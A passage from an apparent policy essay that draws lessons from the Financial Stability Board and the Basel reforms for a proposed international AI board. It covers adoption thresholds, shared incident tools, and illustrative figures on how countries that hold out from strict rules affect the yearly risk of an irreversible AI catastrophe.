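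Complexity also matters. The rules on market risk and on changes in the value of derivatives when a trading partner becomes less creditworthy have the widest gaps, and they are among the most technical parts of the package. But the EU postponed its market-risk rules after finishing them, so complexity does not explain that delay. The European Commission said it wanted to align with other major jurisdictions so that European banks could compete on equal terms. Similarly, some members said they had not adopted minimum collateral rules on loans secured by securities because others had put them off for years.

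The delay began in the United States because of domestic politics. It probably spread because countries waited for one another to act, as the two-state example would predict.

An AI board could reduce the risk of going first by having a burdensome rule take effect only when enough countries have adopted it. The Paris climate agreement, for example, took effect once at least 55 countries with 55 percent of emissions had joined. But the United States has such a large share of frontier AI development that it could hold up any rule whose threshold is based on share. The condition should therefore apply only to rules that put a developer at a real disadvantage, and not to easy ones such as reporting serious incidents.

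The Basel Committee left some of the hardest questions in the Basel packages until governments had lost interest in them. This suggests that an AI board should draft its most demanding rules early, even if no member will adopt them yet, so that they are ready in the first year or two after a serious accident.

### What the FSB added

Governments would have tightened many rules after 2008 even without the FSB. The US Treasury proposed central clearing of derivatives in May 2009, four months before the G20 made its commitments on derivatives. Switzerland had good reason to demand more capital from two banks that were enormous compared with its economy. In such cases, the international standard mainly helped countries align the details and reassured each of them that others were doing something similar.

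The FSB's influence is clearer where a country had no recent disaster of its own. China had no banking collapse in 2008, yet it has required its largest banks to meet the TLAC standard on the FSB's later timetable for emerging economies. It probably would not have chosen that standard and those dates independently. The FSB also made a large difference to arrangements that no country could create alone, such as the crisis management groups and the legal entity identifier, which had 2.8 million active codes by July 2025.

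For AI, this favors starting with shared tools, such as a common incident form or an emergency contact list. These tools have little value until several countries use them, so a board can add something that would not otherwise exist. Whether the United States limits its own developers will depend much more on American politics than on a board.

### When one country holds out

Partial adoption of the FSB's reforms still leaves the world better off than no reform would have. If 20 countries strengthen their banks and four do not, there are fewer weak banks to fail, and the strong ones can better withstand a failure elsewhere. Even a severe financial crisis ends, and governments can then correct their mistakes.

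Some harms from AI could be irreversible, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus or a permanent loss of control. One view is that strict rules are then nearly worthless unless every country adopts them, because a single careless country is enough to cause the catastrophe. To test this with invented figures, suppose five countries have frontier developers, and each independently has a 2 percent chance a year of causing an irreversible catastrophe under lax rules and a 0.2 percent chance under strict ones.

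| Countries with strict rules | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Years until the chance reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 7 |
| Four of five | 2.8% | 25 |
| All five | 1.0% | 69 |

With one hold-out, the yearly danger falls by about 70 percent, a large gain, although most of the remaining danger comes from the hold-out. The extra 18 years are also valuable if governments use them to develop better safeguards or persuade the last country to join, but otherwise partial adoption only postpones the disaster.

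The result depends heavily on which country holds out. Suppose the leading country's risk under lax rules is 6 percent a year and each of the other four's is 1 percent, with strict rules again cutting each risk by nine-tenths. If the other four adopt strict rules and the leader does not, the combined yearly risk falls from 9.7 to 6.4 percent. If only the leader adopts them, it falls to 4.5 percent. A board with many members but without the United States or China could achieve less than a deal with the leading country alone.

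Partial adoption could backfire if developers moved to the hold-out, or if its government took more risks to exploit its rivals' caution. In the example with equal countries, the hold-out's risk would have to rise from 2 to almost 9 percent a year before the world was worse off than with no strict rules. Such an increase seems unlikely under ordinary commercial rules, since developers need customers, power and chips, and cannot easily move all of them. It is more plausible under a general slowdown, because one country could use the pause to take a decisive lead.

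Defensive measures lose much less of their value when a country refuses to take part. A country that repairs its software quickly, or can run its hospitals without a particular model, is safer whatever other governments do, so governments can adopt these measures without waiting for a rival. For limits on the most dangerous models, they should treat the agreement of both the United States and China as a condition of success, and should not consider the work nearly finished after 22 adoptions out of 24.
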